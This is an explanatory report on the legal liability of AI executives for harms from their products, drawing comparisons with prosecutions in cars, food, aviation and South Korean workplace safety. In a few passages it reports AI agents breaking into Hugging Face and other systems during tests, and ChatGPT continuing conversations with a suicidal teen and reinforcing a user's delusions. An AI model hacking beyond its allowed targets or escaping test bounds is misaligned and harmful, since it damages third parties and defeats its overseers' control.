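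Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They allege that Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to May 2024 so it would come a day before a Google event. According to the family, this compressed months of planned safety testing into a week, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. The family's case against Altman depends on proving that he made these decisions himself.

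Some of the family's evidence comes from a document OpenAI published voluntarily, the GPT-5 system card, which compares the new model with GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a perfect score on single requests for self-harm instructions, but scored 73.5% in conversations with several turns, which are closer to how Adam used it. The Raines cite the difference as evidence that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o unrealistically.

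OpenAI published the 73.5% figure more than a year after the launch and nearly four months after Adam's death. It suggests that a better test would have found the weakness in 2024, but it does not show that Altman knew about it. The family can reply that he didn't know because he had cut the testing short. If a jury agreed, his lack of knowledge would support the family's case.

The family also says that OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. These flags are good evidence about the company, which had a record of his distress and kept the conversation going, but much weaker evidence about Altman, who presumably never saw them. OpenAI denies that it caused the death. It says that ChatGPT urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he broke the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

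Other families have since made similar claims. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman on behalf of four people who died by suicide and three who said ChatGPT had harmed their mental health. A month later, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions about her and that Altman overrode safety objections to GPT-4o.

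The suits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, concern what OpenAI knew about a particular user. OpenAI staff had flagged the shooter's account months earlier and discussed whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but didn't alert them. Families of the victims have sued OpenAI, and some have also sued Altman. Because employees had discussed this user, the families don't need a failure rate to show that the company had a warning. They would still have to connect Altman to the decision not to alert the police.

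By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and danger to the public, Axios reported. No court is known to have ruled on whether Altman can be held personally liable in any of the families' cases.

### States that have sued Altman

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) calls naming him "an unusual escalation". The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Attorney General James Uthmeier told reporters that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026).

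In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and directed the product's safety policies. If Florida can prove this, it will have strong evidence that he took part. But the state claims personal knowledge only of what the defendants said in public. It makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", a standard legal phrase for things that a claimant believes but cannot yet prove. Its description of how Altman runs the company relies partly on a *New Yorker* article based on interviews with more than a hundred people.

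Florida can more easily prove what Altman said. For example, he promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state argues that such marketing was deceptive because the product often gets things wrong, but a court might dismiss that slogan as ordinary sales talk. A specific promise that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers would be harder to defend, but Florida would need to show that Altman made or approved it.

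The complaint also shows how litigation can expose a leader's private thoughts. It quotes the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which became public in Elon Musk's separate lawsuit against the company. According to the state, OpenAI executives were considering in 2017 whether to "just flip to a for-profit" and noted that making the money "sounds great and all". Musk's case was about OpenAI's change into a business, not a flaw in its products, but a court that can make a company's president read his diary to a jury can also demand a memo about red-team results.

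Florida has spent much of its suit against OpenAI and Altman arguing over which court should hear it. The state had disclaimed any federal claim to stay in its own courts, but the case still ended up in federal court. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported that a federal judge returned it in September. The dispute took three and a half months and did not resolve what Altman did.

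Two weeks later, Florida asked the state court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without guardrails set by a third party, and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The state cited the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models had broken into other organisations' systems (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). An order addressed to Altman could affect him sooner than a damages claim, because it would give him a personal legal duty before any trial, and he could be fined or jailed for contempt if he disobeyed it. There has been no report of the court granting one.

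Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman over what they said about ChatGPT's safety. Other states have sued only companies, even where the evidence looks stronger. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and its subsidiary X Corp over sexualised images of real people made by xAI's chatbot, Grok. The states accuse the companies of deliberately setting weak safeguards to attract users to a lagging product, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026), a French summary of a *Wired* report. The states cite safety instructions to presume good faith and not to assume that words such as "teenage" and "girl" meant a minor. They also say that tens of thousands of xAI's reports to the national child-protection hotline were incomplete, so hotline staff could not act in 90% of cases.

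Somebody at the company wrote those instructions, and somebody probably approved them. If the suits reach discovery, the states could learn who did, and they might then be able to add individuals as defendants.

### Criminal investigations in Florida and France

Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Prosecutors opened it in spring 2026 after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the suspect in the 2025 Florida State University shooting, which killed two people. The investigation was still open when Florida filed its civil suit, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. No one at OpenAI is known to have been charged.

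Prosecutors would have trouble charging Altman. A person is normally guilty of helping with a crime only if they intended it to succeed, and a chief executive who has never heard of the user can hardly have intended that. Manslaughter would not require that intent, but it would still be hard to prove. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reported that in September Uthmeier proposed a law that would create criminal penalties for corporations when their chatbots engage in crimes. The proposal is aimed at companies, and it suggests that he doubts the current law is enough, though he may only want a clearer one.

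The widow of a man killed in the shooting has sued OpenAI in federal court. She argued in a recent filing that free speech rights did not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The parties are still arguing about legal defences 18 months after the shooting.

French prosecutors are pursuing Elon Musk personally. The Paris prosecutor's office first investigated whether his social network, X, had manipulated its algorithms and extracted data fraudulently. It later added suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images and Grok's creation of sexual deepfakes. Musk failed to appear for questioning on 20 April 2026. On 7 May the office handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris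 public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

Being placed under formal investigation (*mise en examen*) is more serious than being a suspect, but it does not always lead to a trial. The judges need serious or consistent evidence that the person may have taken part in an offence, and they can later drop the case. If Musk ignores a summons, they can issue a warrant with the same legal effect. They apparently had not placed him under formal investigation by late August, when *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported that the head of the office's cybercrime section was calling for it in a forthcoming book. Musk has called the initial investigation "politically motivated", and a prosecutor's book about an open case may help his lawyers argue this.

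It is not yet clear what Musk is alleged to have known about Grok's flaws. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, several months before Grok's sexual images caused an international scandal, so any case against her would presumably be about earlier conduct. The French investigation could still test whether a leader who learns that a model is producing illegal images, and can turn the feature off, becomes criminally responsible for leaving it on.

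### Investigations after the 2026 break-ins

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. More than a dozen state attorneys general then asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the attack, which could lead to cases under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws, according to Axios. Companies often delete old messages automatically, so this kind of request can determine whether anyone can later prove who knew about a warning.

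In August, Alabama went further and subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether the company had broken consumer-protection laws. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), names Altman in its headline and identifies him as OpenAI's chief executive, but it contains no specific accusation against him. California's November lawsuit over OpenAI's testing is also a civil case.

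A criminal hacking charge against an OpenAI executive would probably fail on the facts now public. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to hack a test target, but there is no public evidence that anyone wanted them to hack Hugging Face. Resuming the tests after agents had compromised the company's package store may have been reckless, but carelessly letting an agent escape is not the same offence as intentionally breaking in.

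It is also unclear which executive knew enough, since the early warnings apparently did not reach the leaders who could have stopped the tests. A plaintiff alleging negligence could ask why nobody told them, but one whose claim depends on knowledge would have to find someone who had been told.

### Cruise and Uber

Both driving cases are over, so slow courts cannot explain why no leader was punished.

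In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written report to the national car safety agency, NHTSA, left out the dragging.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials the next day. Staff played a video of the crash at several of these meetings without pointing out the dragging, and some officials may not have seen it because of connection problems. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive anyone.

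In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree to drop a charge if the company keeps its promises. It also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to a California regulator. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise.

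Prosecutors did not charge any individuals. They would have had to show that a particular person knew the report was misleading and intended it to influence officials. The investigators' finding about intent would have made that difficult, and the number of people involved may have made it harder, because each could assume someone else was telling the regulators.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other executives the next month. Losing a job can hurt more than a fine, but it isn't a legal consequence. No court examined what Vogt had known, and he remained free to run another company. By May 2024, his new robotics business had raised $150 million.

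The Uber crash was worse, and prosecutors charged the car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Vasquez was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone, and a camera inside the car had filmed her looking down.

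The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez's inattention was the immediate cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, so nobody else was there to notice that Vasquez wasn't watching.

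Uber's leaders had received a warning very similar to the memo about the chatbot. Five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and other senior staff. Miller wrote that the cars were routinely having accidents and urged the unit to make its testing safer. The news site The Information made the email public months later.

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable but did not publish a detailed explanation. Another prosecutor's office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody charged Meyhofer or any other executive.

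Prosecutors probably chose the driver, Vasquez, because they had a video of her failing to do her job seconds before a death. The managers were harder to connect to the death, because they had made their decisions months earlier and Miller's email had not predicted this crash. But those decisions raised the risk for everyone near a test car and affected many more journeys than Vasquez's did. If prosecutors charge only the person closest to a death, the managers who decided how much protection to provide against that person's mistakes face little risk of prosecution.

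### Founders who misled investors

Founders face greater legal risk when they lie about AI to investors. In 2024, Paul Roberts, the former chief executive of the advertising company Kubient, pleaded guilty to securities fraud. Kubient sold software that was supposed to use AI to detect fake advertising traffic. Before going public in 2020, it reported about $1.3 million in revenue for testing the software on customers' data. The tests had not taken place, and Roberts had told employees to produce fake results. A judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

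Roberts shows that a court can send an executive to prison over false test results for an AI product. But the law he broke protects investors, and prosecutors did not have to show that the software had injured anyone.

In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million for the shopping app, which he said used AI to complete purchases. Prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was effectively zero, that workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, and that Saniger restricted employees' access to the automation figures. If he did, the figures would be strong evidence, because they could show that he knew the truth while telling investors something else. In 2024, prosecutors also charged Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment company Joonko, with lying to investors about its customers and its use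 of AI. Neither founder is known to have been convicted.

Some founders have settled. In October 2024, Itai Liptz agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had accused him of making false claims about his company's AI trading software. A board member, Clifford Boro, agreed to pay $60,000. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

These cases are easier to prove than claims over unsafe chatbots. A founder tells investors something specific, usually in writing, and a company record shows it was false. Investors can say how much they lost. A family suing over a suicide has to prove that carelessness caused the death.

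### How far the cases have got

This table counts only cases against founders and senior executives. The left column covers harm from AI products, including self-driving cars, and the right column covers false claims to investors.

| Stage | Unsafe products | False claims to investors |
|---|---|---|
| **Suits filed** | At least a dozen, including *Garcia*, *Raine*, Florida and Texas | Civil cases against Roberts, Saniger and Raz, among others |
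| **Claims that survived dismissal** | No known ruling that a leader could be liable; the judge in *Garcia* had not settled whether she had power over the founders | No such ruling among the cases described here |
| **Settlements** | Character.AI's founders, terms secret | Liptz and Boro |
| **Judgments after trial** | None known | None among the cases described here |
| **Criminal charges** | None known; prosecutors in Paris want Musk placed under formal investigation | Roberts, Saniger and Raz |
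| **Convictions** | None known | Roberts |

Tsetis has in mind the two empty-looking rows on judgments and convictions for unsafe products, but they are weak evidence that AI leaders are immune. Most of the suits are recent. The Raines sued 15 months ago, and Florida six months ago. By comparison, Roberts pleaded guilty four years after Kubient sold its shares, and Vasquez five years after the crash. Even strong claims against Altman might not have reached a jury yet.

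Settlements may keep some claims from reaching trial. A family can reasonably prefer compensation now to years in court, and a company has good reason to pay before its chief executive has to testify. If the Raines settled on secret terms, as Garcia did, the public would still not know whether Altman had overruled his safety staff.

Some of the claims are also weak on the evidence made public so far. Nobody has produced a document showing that Altman received a specific test result and released the model anyway. The Raines come closest with their allegation about shortened testing. Courts can force companies to produce more evidence, which could strengthen the claims.

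Prosecutors had years to charge an executive at Cruise or Uber, so delay does not explain why they charged none. Senior leaders at Cruise knew about the dragging, and the company admitted to filing a false report and was fined. At Uber, the head of the unit had received a written warning five days before a woman died, but the case ended with a guilty plea from the company's driver.

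## Are executives in other industries punished for known defects, and does it change conduct?

Prosecutors charged no executive over the Cruise or Uber crashes, and executives in other industries usually avoid charges too. When a large American company settles a criminal case, prosecutors charge individuals only about a third of the time, and rarely the chief executive. Executives who go to prison over a dangerous product have often lied about it or kept quiet when they had a duty to speak.

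It is less clear that punishing executives makes anyone safer. South Korea has convicted dozens of executives over deaths at work under a law that took effect in 2022, but a study of the law's first two years found no significant fall in deaths.

### How often prosecutors charge individuals

*The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett, 2015) examined 306 American agreements of the kind that let Cruise and General Motors avoid conviction. Prosecutors had charged 414 people in related cases. Most were middle managers, and only 26 were chief executives. Of the 308 people who pleaded guilty or lost at trial, 128 received jail time.

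Prosecutors rely heavily on the company's own investigation to learn who did what, and the leaders who control it may prefer to blame someone junior. *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2016) quotes Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, calling this person "the vice president in charge of going to jail". In 2015 Yates announced that companies would get no credit for cooperating unless they identified everyone involved. Garrett's *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (2019) found no noticeable rise in charges against individuals afterwards.

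Small companies are different, as figures from the US Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* suggest.

| US cases | Period | Number of organisations or agreements | Share with charges against individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Settlements without conviction** (Garrett) | 2001–2014 | 306 | 34% |
| **Settlements without conviction** (Garrett) | 2001–2018 | 497 | 27% |
| **Plea agreements with public companies** (Garrett) | 2001–2018 | 169 | 28% |
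| **All convicted organisations** (US Sentencing Commission) | Fiscal 2025 | 110 | 62% |

The 27% is low partly because many Swiss banks settled tax cases in 2015 and prosecutors charged none of their staff. The share for 2017 and 2018 was 32%. The 62% is high probably because two-thirds of the convicted organisations had fewer than 50 employees. The owner of a small firm often makes the bad decision, so prosecutors don't have to trace it through layers of management. Only 7% of these organisations had publicly traded shares. OpenAI and Google are much more like the companies in Garrett's data.

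Price-fixing cases show that prosecutors can charge individuals at large companies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Corporations & Individuals Charged* (2025), its antitrust lawyers charged 275 people and 91 companies between 2016 and 2025, or about three people per company. But price-fixing is a crime that particular people commit by making a deal with a competitor. The first company to confess can also escape prosecution, which gives each conspirator a reason to give evidence against the others. Approving a flawed product, by contrast, is usually lawful and involves no rival conspirator who could confess.

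Prosecutors seldom use the responsible corporate officer doctrine, even though it lets them charge executives without having to prove that they knew of the violation. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* found only 13 such cases since 2000, against executives of six drug and device companies. All 13 ended in conviction, 11 of them through guilty pleas. *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (Bentivoglio, Bragg et al., 2018) found that prosecutors had mostly used the doctrine against people who allegedly knew about the misconduct or took part in it.

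Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran an Iowa egg company linked to a large salmonella outbreak in 2010. Both pleaded guilty as responsible officers, though prosecutors did not allege that either man knew the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences. Faegre Baker Daniels' *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (2017) reports that the sentences surprised many in the food industry, where executives rarely go to prison.

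The Justice Department still says it wants to punish individuals. Todd Blanche, then its second-ranking official, called individual accountability the "strongest deterrent" to corporate misconduct, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Leaders Affirm New Approach to Corporate Criminal Enforcement*. But Common Dreams, quoting a newspaper investigation, reports that the department charged no individuals in recent cases involving Alibaba, EagleBank and Abbott Laboratories, even though prosecutors thought executives or managers were involved.

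### Peanuts, dehumidifiers and air bags

The Peanut Corporation of America had test results showing salmonella in some of its products. It shipped them anyway, certified as clean, and shipped others before their results were back. When a delay threatened one order, chief executive Stewart Parnell told staff by email to "just ship it". An outbreak in 2008 and 2009 made more than 700 people ill, and nine died.

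In 2015 a judge sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison. His brother Michael, who brokered sales for the company, got 20 years, and the quality manager got five for obstructing the investigation. Prosecutors didn't charge anyone with killing the victims. They relied mainly on the false certificates, which they could compare with the laboratory results, so they didn't need to prove which jar of peanut paste had made which person ill.

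The Gree case shows what can happen when failing to report a known defect is a crime. Charley Loh and Simon Chu were part-owners and top executives of Gree USA, which imported dehumidifiers from China. In July 2012 a customer sent them a video of one burning, and the next month Chu had the plastic tested, according to *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First Ever Criminal Prosecution* (2025). American law required them to report a dangerous defect to the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately. Instead, prosecutors said, they sold another 285,596 defective machines in the first four months of 2013 (Courthouse News, *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers*, 2025).

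A jury convicted both men in 2023 of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the commission. In June 2025 Loh received 40 months in prison and Chu 38. The judge did not hold them responsible for fires that happened before they knew for certain about the danger. If a similar law covered the chatbot, the memo's date would matter in the same way.

Loh's lawyer complained that the Chinese manufacturer had pressed his client to delay a recall and had then received only a $91 million penalty. A prosecutor replied that it was practically impossible to prosecute people living in China. Both Americans appealed, according to Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). No decision is known.

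The reporting duty dates from the 1970s, but this case was the first of its kind and may remain unusual. In April 2026 another importer, Royal Sovereign, received an $8 million fine for wilfully failing to report dangerous air conditioners. Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026) lists only the company as a defendant.

Nobody went to prison in the United States over Takata's air bags, whose inflators could burst and fire metal fragments at the driver. The inflators have killed more than 30 people worldwide. Takata admitted that it had given carmakers false or misleading test data for about 15 years. It pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 and agreed to pay $1 billion.

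Prosecutors charged three Takata executives with falsifying the test reports. All three were Japanese and hard to bring to trial in the United States, and no American court is known to have tried them. Prosecutors did not charge the chief executive, Shigehisa Takada. Many AI developers also have leaders or parent companies abroad, and an American prosecutor might have no more success prosecuting them.

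### Boeing's pilot and its chief executive

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration to leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals, and many pilots did not know it existed.

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, who had been the MAX's chief technical pilot. In November 2016, Forkner found in a simulator that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than he had told the regulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors said he then deliberately kept quiet, which saved Boeing the cost of extra pilot training.

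Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud after less than two hours of deliberation. The message showed only that Forkner had been wrong in the past, although it looked like a confession. To convict him, the jury had to believe that he later intended to deceive someone. An AI tester who writes "we told them it was safe and it isn't" might have a similar defence.

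Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, faced only a civil case, over what the company told investors after the first crash. Boeing had called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although it already knew that MCAS posed a safety problem and was redesigning the system. Muilenburg paid $1 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2022, without admitting or denying its findings. He had left Boeing with benefits worth about $62 million.

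Boeing first avoided trial through a $2.5 billion agreement, with most of the money going to airlines and victims' families. Prosecutors later decided it had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The Justice Department then gave it another deal that avoided a conviction. *Prosecution Deferred* (2025), a law review article about the case, argues that prosecutors should offer individuals this kind of second chance more often.

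### Two security officers

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in November 2016, when hackers told him they had stolen data on 57 million passengers and drivers. Ten days earlier he had testified to the Federal Trade Commission about a previous breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who find security flaws. It also had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. The public and the commission found out a year later, when a new chief executive disclosed the breach.

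In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a crime, and an appeal court upheld the verdict in 2025. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, knew about the breach and the payment, but prosecutors did not charge him, and the sentencing judge questioned why.

The case against Timothy Brown, the head of security at SolarWinds, is closer to the problem of an untruthful system card. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to the company's software, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown in 2023, alleging that the company's website described strong password and access controls while Brown had warned colleagues that the company's most important assets were "very vulnerable".

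In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case, including a claim that SolarWinds had said too little after the attack. He let the fraud claim over the website continue, because describing weak security as strong might have been an offence even though having weak security was not. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether Brown had deceived anyone. Brown still spent two years as a defendant. The SEC did not sue SolarWinds' chief executives.

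### Why hiding a defect is easier to punish

The DeCosters got three months for selling eggs that they apparently did not know were contaminated, while Stewart Parnell got 28 years for selling peanut products after his company had certified them as clean. The other cases also depended mainly on what someone had said, or failed to say, about a danger. A few famous cases can't show how common this is, and none of the counts above sorts charges this way. But it is probably common because, as with the founders who misled investors, a false statement is easier to prove than an unreasonable decision.

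The top person went to prison at the Peanut Corporation and Gree USA, which were privately owned and run by people close to the details. At Boeing, Uber and SolarWinds, the authorities mainly targeted someone below the chief executive. Sullivan and Brown were senior, but they were also responsible for what their companies said about security. An AI company's head of safety would be in the same position.

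Fear of prosecution hasn't led many guilty companies to report their crimes. According to the US Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), only 1.5% of the organisations sentenced under its rules on fines between 1992 and 2021 got credit for reporting the crime before an investigation, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility. The true share of offenders who confess is probably higher, because prosecutors may reward a confession by not seeking a conviction, which would keep the company out of these figures.

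### South Korea's test of harsher punishment

South Korea's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2021), which took effect in January 2022, allows courts to punish executives directly. If someone dies because an executive failed to set up proper safety arrangements, the executive faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000). The Act covers workers, as well as members of the public harmed by certain products and facilities, but nearly all the evidence about its effects comes from workplaces.

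Korean courts rarely jail executives convicted over serious accidents. *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 '집행유예'* (Jang, 2026) reports that 85 executives had final convictions by June 2026, of whom three went to prison and 77 received suspended sentences. The average company fine was 98 million won, about 2% of the maximum. Cases also move slowly. Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee* reports that 73% of the 1,252 cases that parliament's research service examined in 2025 were still unresolved.

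The harshest sentences followed a fire at the battery maker Aricell, which killed 23 workers in June 2024. A district court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son, a senior manager, to 15 years each. An appeal court cut this to four years for the father and seven for the son, partly because the company had compensated families. The Supreme Court upheld both sentences in October 2026, according to *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (Jung, 2026). The court agreed that Aricell's rules for assessing risk had not properly addressed the danger of lithium explosions. The two men were punished for a poor safety system, and prosecutors did not need a false certificate to convict them.

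The former head of the steelmaker SeAH Besteel fared better. Five workers had died in accidents at one of the company's plants since the Act took effect. In November 2026 a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence, Kim (2026) reports in *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*.

The Act at first covered only workplaces with at least 50 employees and large construction projects. To test whether it saved lives, Park, Woo and Lee compared how accident rates changed in covered and uncovered businesses between 2017 and 2023 (a method called difference-in-differences). If deaths had fallen equally in both groups, something other than the Act would probably have been responsible. They found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths that they could attribute to the Act.

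The study did find a fall in work-related disease in construction. This is weaker evidence of the Act's effect than it seems, because many such diseases take years to develop and the Act had been in force for only two years. Checking several outcomes in several industries is also likely to produce an occasional result by chance.

The main finding has limits too. Korean courts convicted nobody under the Act until April 2023, so for most of the study period executives had seen no one punished. Smaller firms knew that the Act would cover them from 2024 and may have improved early, which would hide some of its effect. The study shows that the Act had no large and immediate benefit, but the Act may have had a small or slow one.

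More recent figures look better. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives the deaths that officials investigated in the first nine months of each year: 510 in 2022, 459 in 2023, 443 in 2024, 457 in 2025 and 366 in 2026. The 2026 figure is 28% below the 2022 figure, and almost all of the fall since 2023 came between 2025 and 2026.

The Act had been in force for more than four years by then, so the timing fits another explanation better. Xinhua credits stricter inspections and workplace safety efforts. Less building work may also have helped, since fatal accidents are common in construction. Bizhankook reports that construction starts fell about 24% in 2023 and another 6% in 2024. The death rate was also falling long before the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) puts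 it at 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 and 4.31 in 2021.

Harsher punishments may not be enough to reduce accidents, although those imposed so far may have been too light. Korea's sentencing commission is considering a normal range of 18 months to four years for fatal accidents, and up to 15 years in the worst cases. But *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which harsher liability for executives does not guarantee fewer accidents, because the result also depends on how much control executives have over workers.

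Parliament has meanwhile returned to penalising companies financially, and in October 2026 it passed penalties of up to 5% of operating profit for firms with repeated deaths, according to *'3명 이상 산재사망 영업익 5% 과징금' 국회 통과, 아리셀·안전공업에 적용하면?* (Choi, 2026). Some evidence from the US suggests that company liability can work. In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' pollution. The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel estimated in 2021 that the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9%.

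### Named managers and signed accounts

Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named people at financial firms responsible for particular risks. When the Bank of England's regulatory arm evaluated it in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the firms were answering their own regulator. The evaluation also had no comparison group of British banks outside the regime, and banks had many other reasons to behave better after the 2008 financial crisis.

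Regulators have fined few senior managers under the regime, but one of those cases closely resembles an AI launch. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system. The system promptly failed, and some customers could not use their accounts for weeks. Five years later the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had accepted a supplier's assurance that it was ready without properly checking that its subcontractors were ready too. Under similar rules, the head of an AI company could not simply rely on an assurance in a memo that a model was "in line with earlier models".

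The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers evidence on whether a signature makes executives more honest. In 2002 American regulators ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied share prices around the deadline and found no sign that investors cared whether a company's leaders had certified. Beverly Hirtle studied only banks and found that their shares did rise when their leaders certified. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to judge, so a signature may be worth more when buyers can't check the product themselves. This would apply to AI models. However, share prices reflect what investors believed, not whether the accounts became more accurate.

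Managers can raise reported profits by making generous accounting estimates or by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research to save money that quarter. A 2008 study by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that the use of accounting estimates for this purpose grew until 2002 and fell after Sarbanes-Oxley, while changes to the business became more common. Executives seem to have moved from a method that could get them into trouble to a lawful one that may have cost shareholders more.

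The study can't separate the effect of the signature from that of other events around 2002. The Act also tightened audits, and Enron's collapse had frightened finance chiefs. Even so, the shift is a warning for AI. An executive who must certify test results might run easier tests, so that every signed statement would be true but the public would learn less.

### Paperwork, blame and resignations

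Personal liability also gives managers a reason to protect themselves instead of their customers. Two months after Korea's Act took effect, Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* cited someone in the construction industry who described sites as busy with paperwork meant to shield the boss. This is an anecdote, and some of the paperwork may have been useful, since a written risk assessment can prevent an accident if somebody reads it and stops work because of it.

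Safety spending can also displace other spending. A Korean study found that companies in accident-prone industries scored worse on environmental and social measures after the Act, according to Asia Business Daily's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes*. The researchers think companies paid for compliance by cutting other long-term investment. Such ratings are a rough measure, though, and a company that spends less on environmental projects and more on worker safety may have made a good choice.

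Companies can also shift the blame. Some Korean firms appointed chief safety officers after the Act passed, and critics suspected that they were there partly to face prosecution in place of the owner. A safety officer with money, staff and the power to halt production could save lives, but one without these could only help shield the owner from prosecution. The Aricell ruling limits this tactic, because the Supreme Court agreed that the statutory duties belonged to the chief executive.

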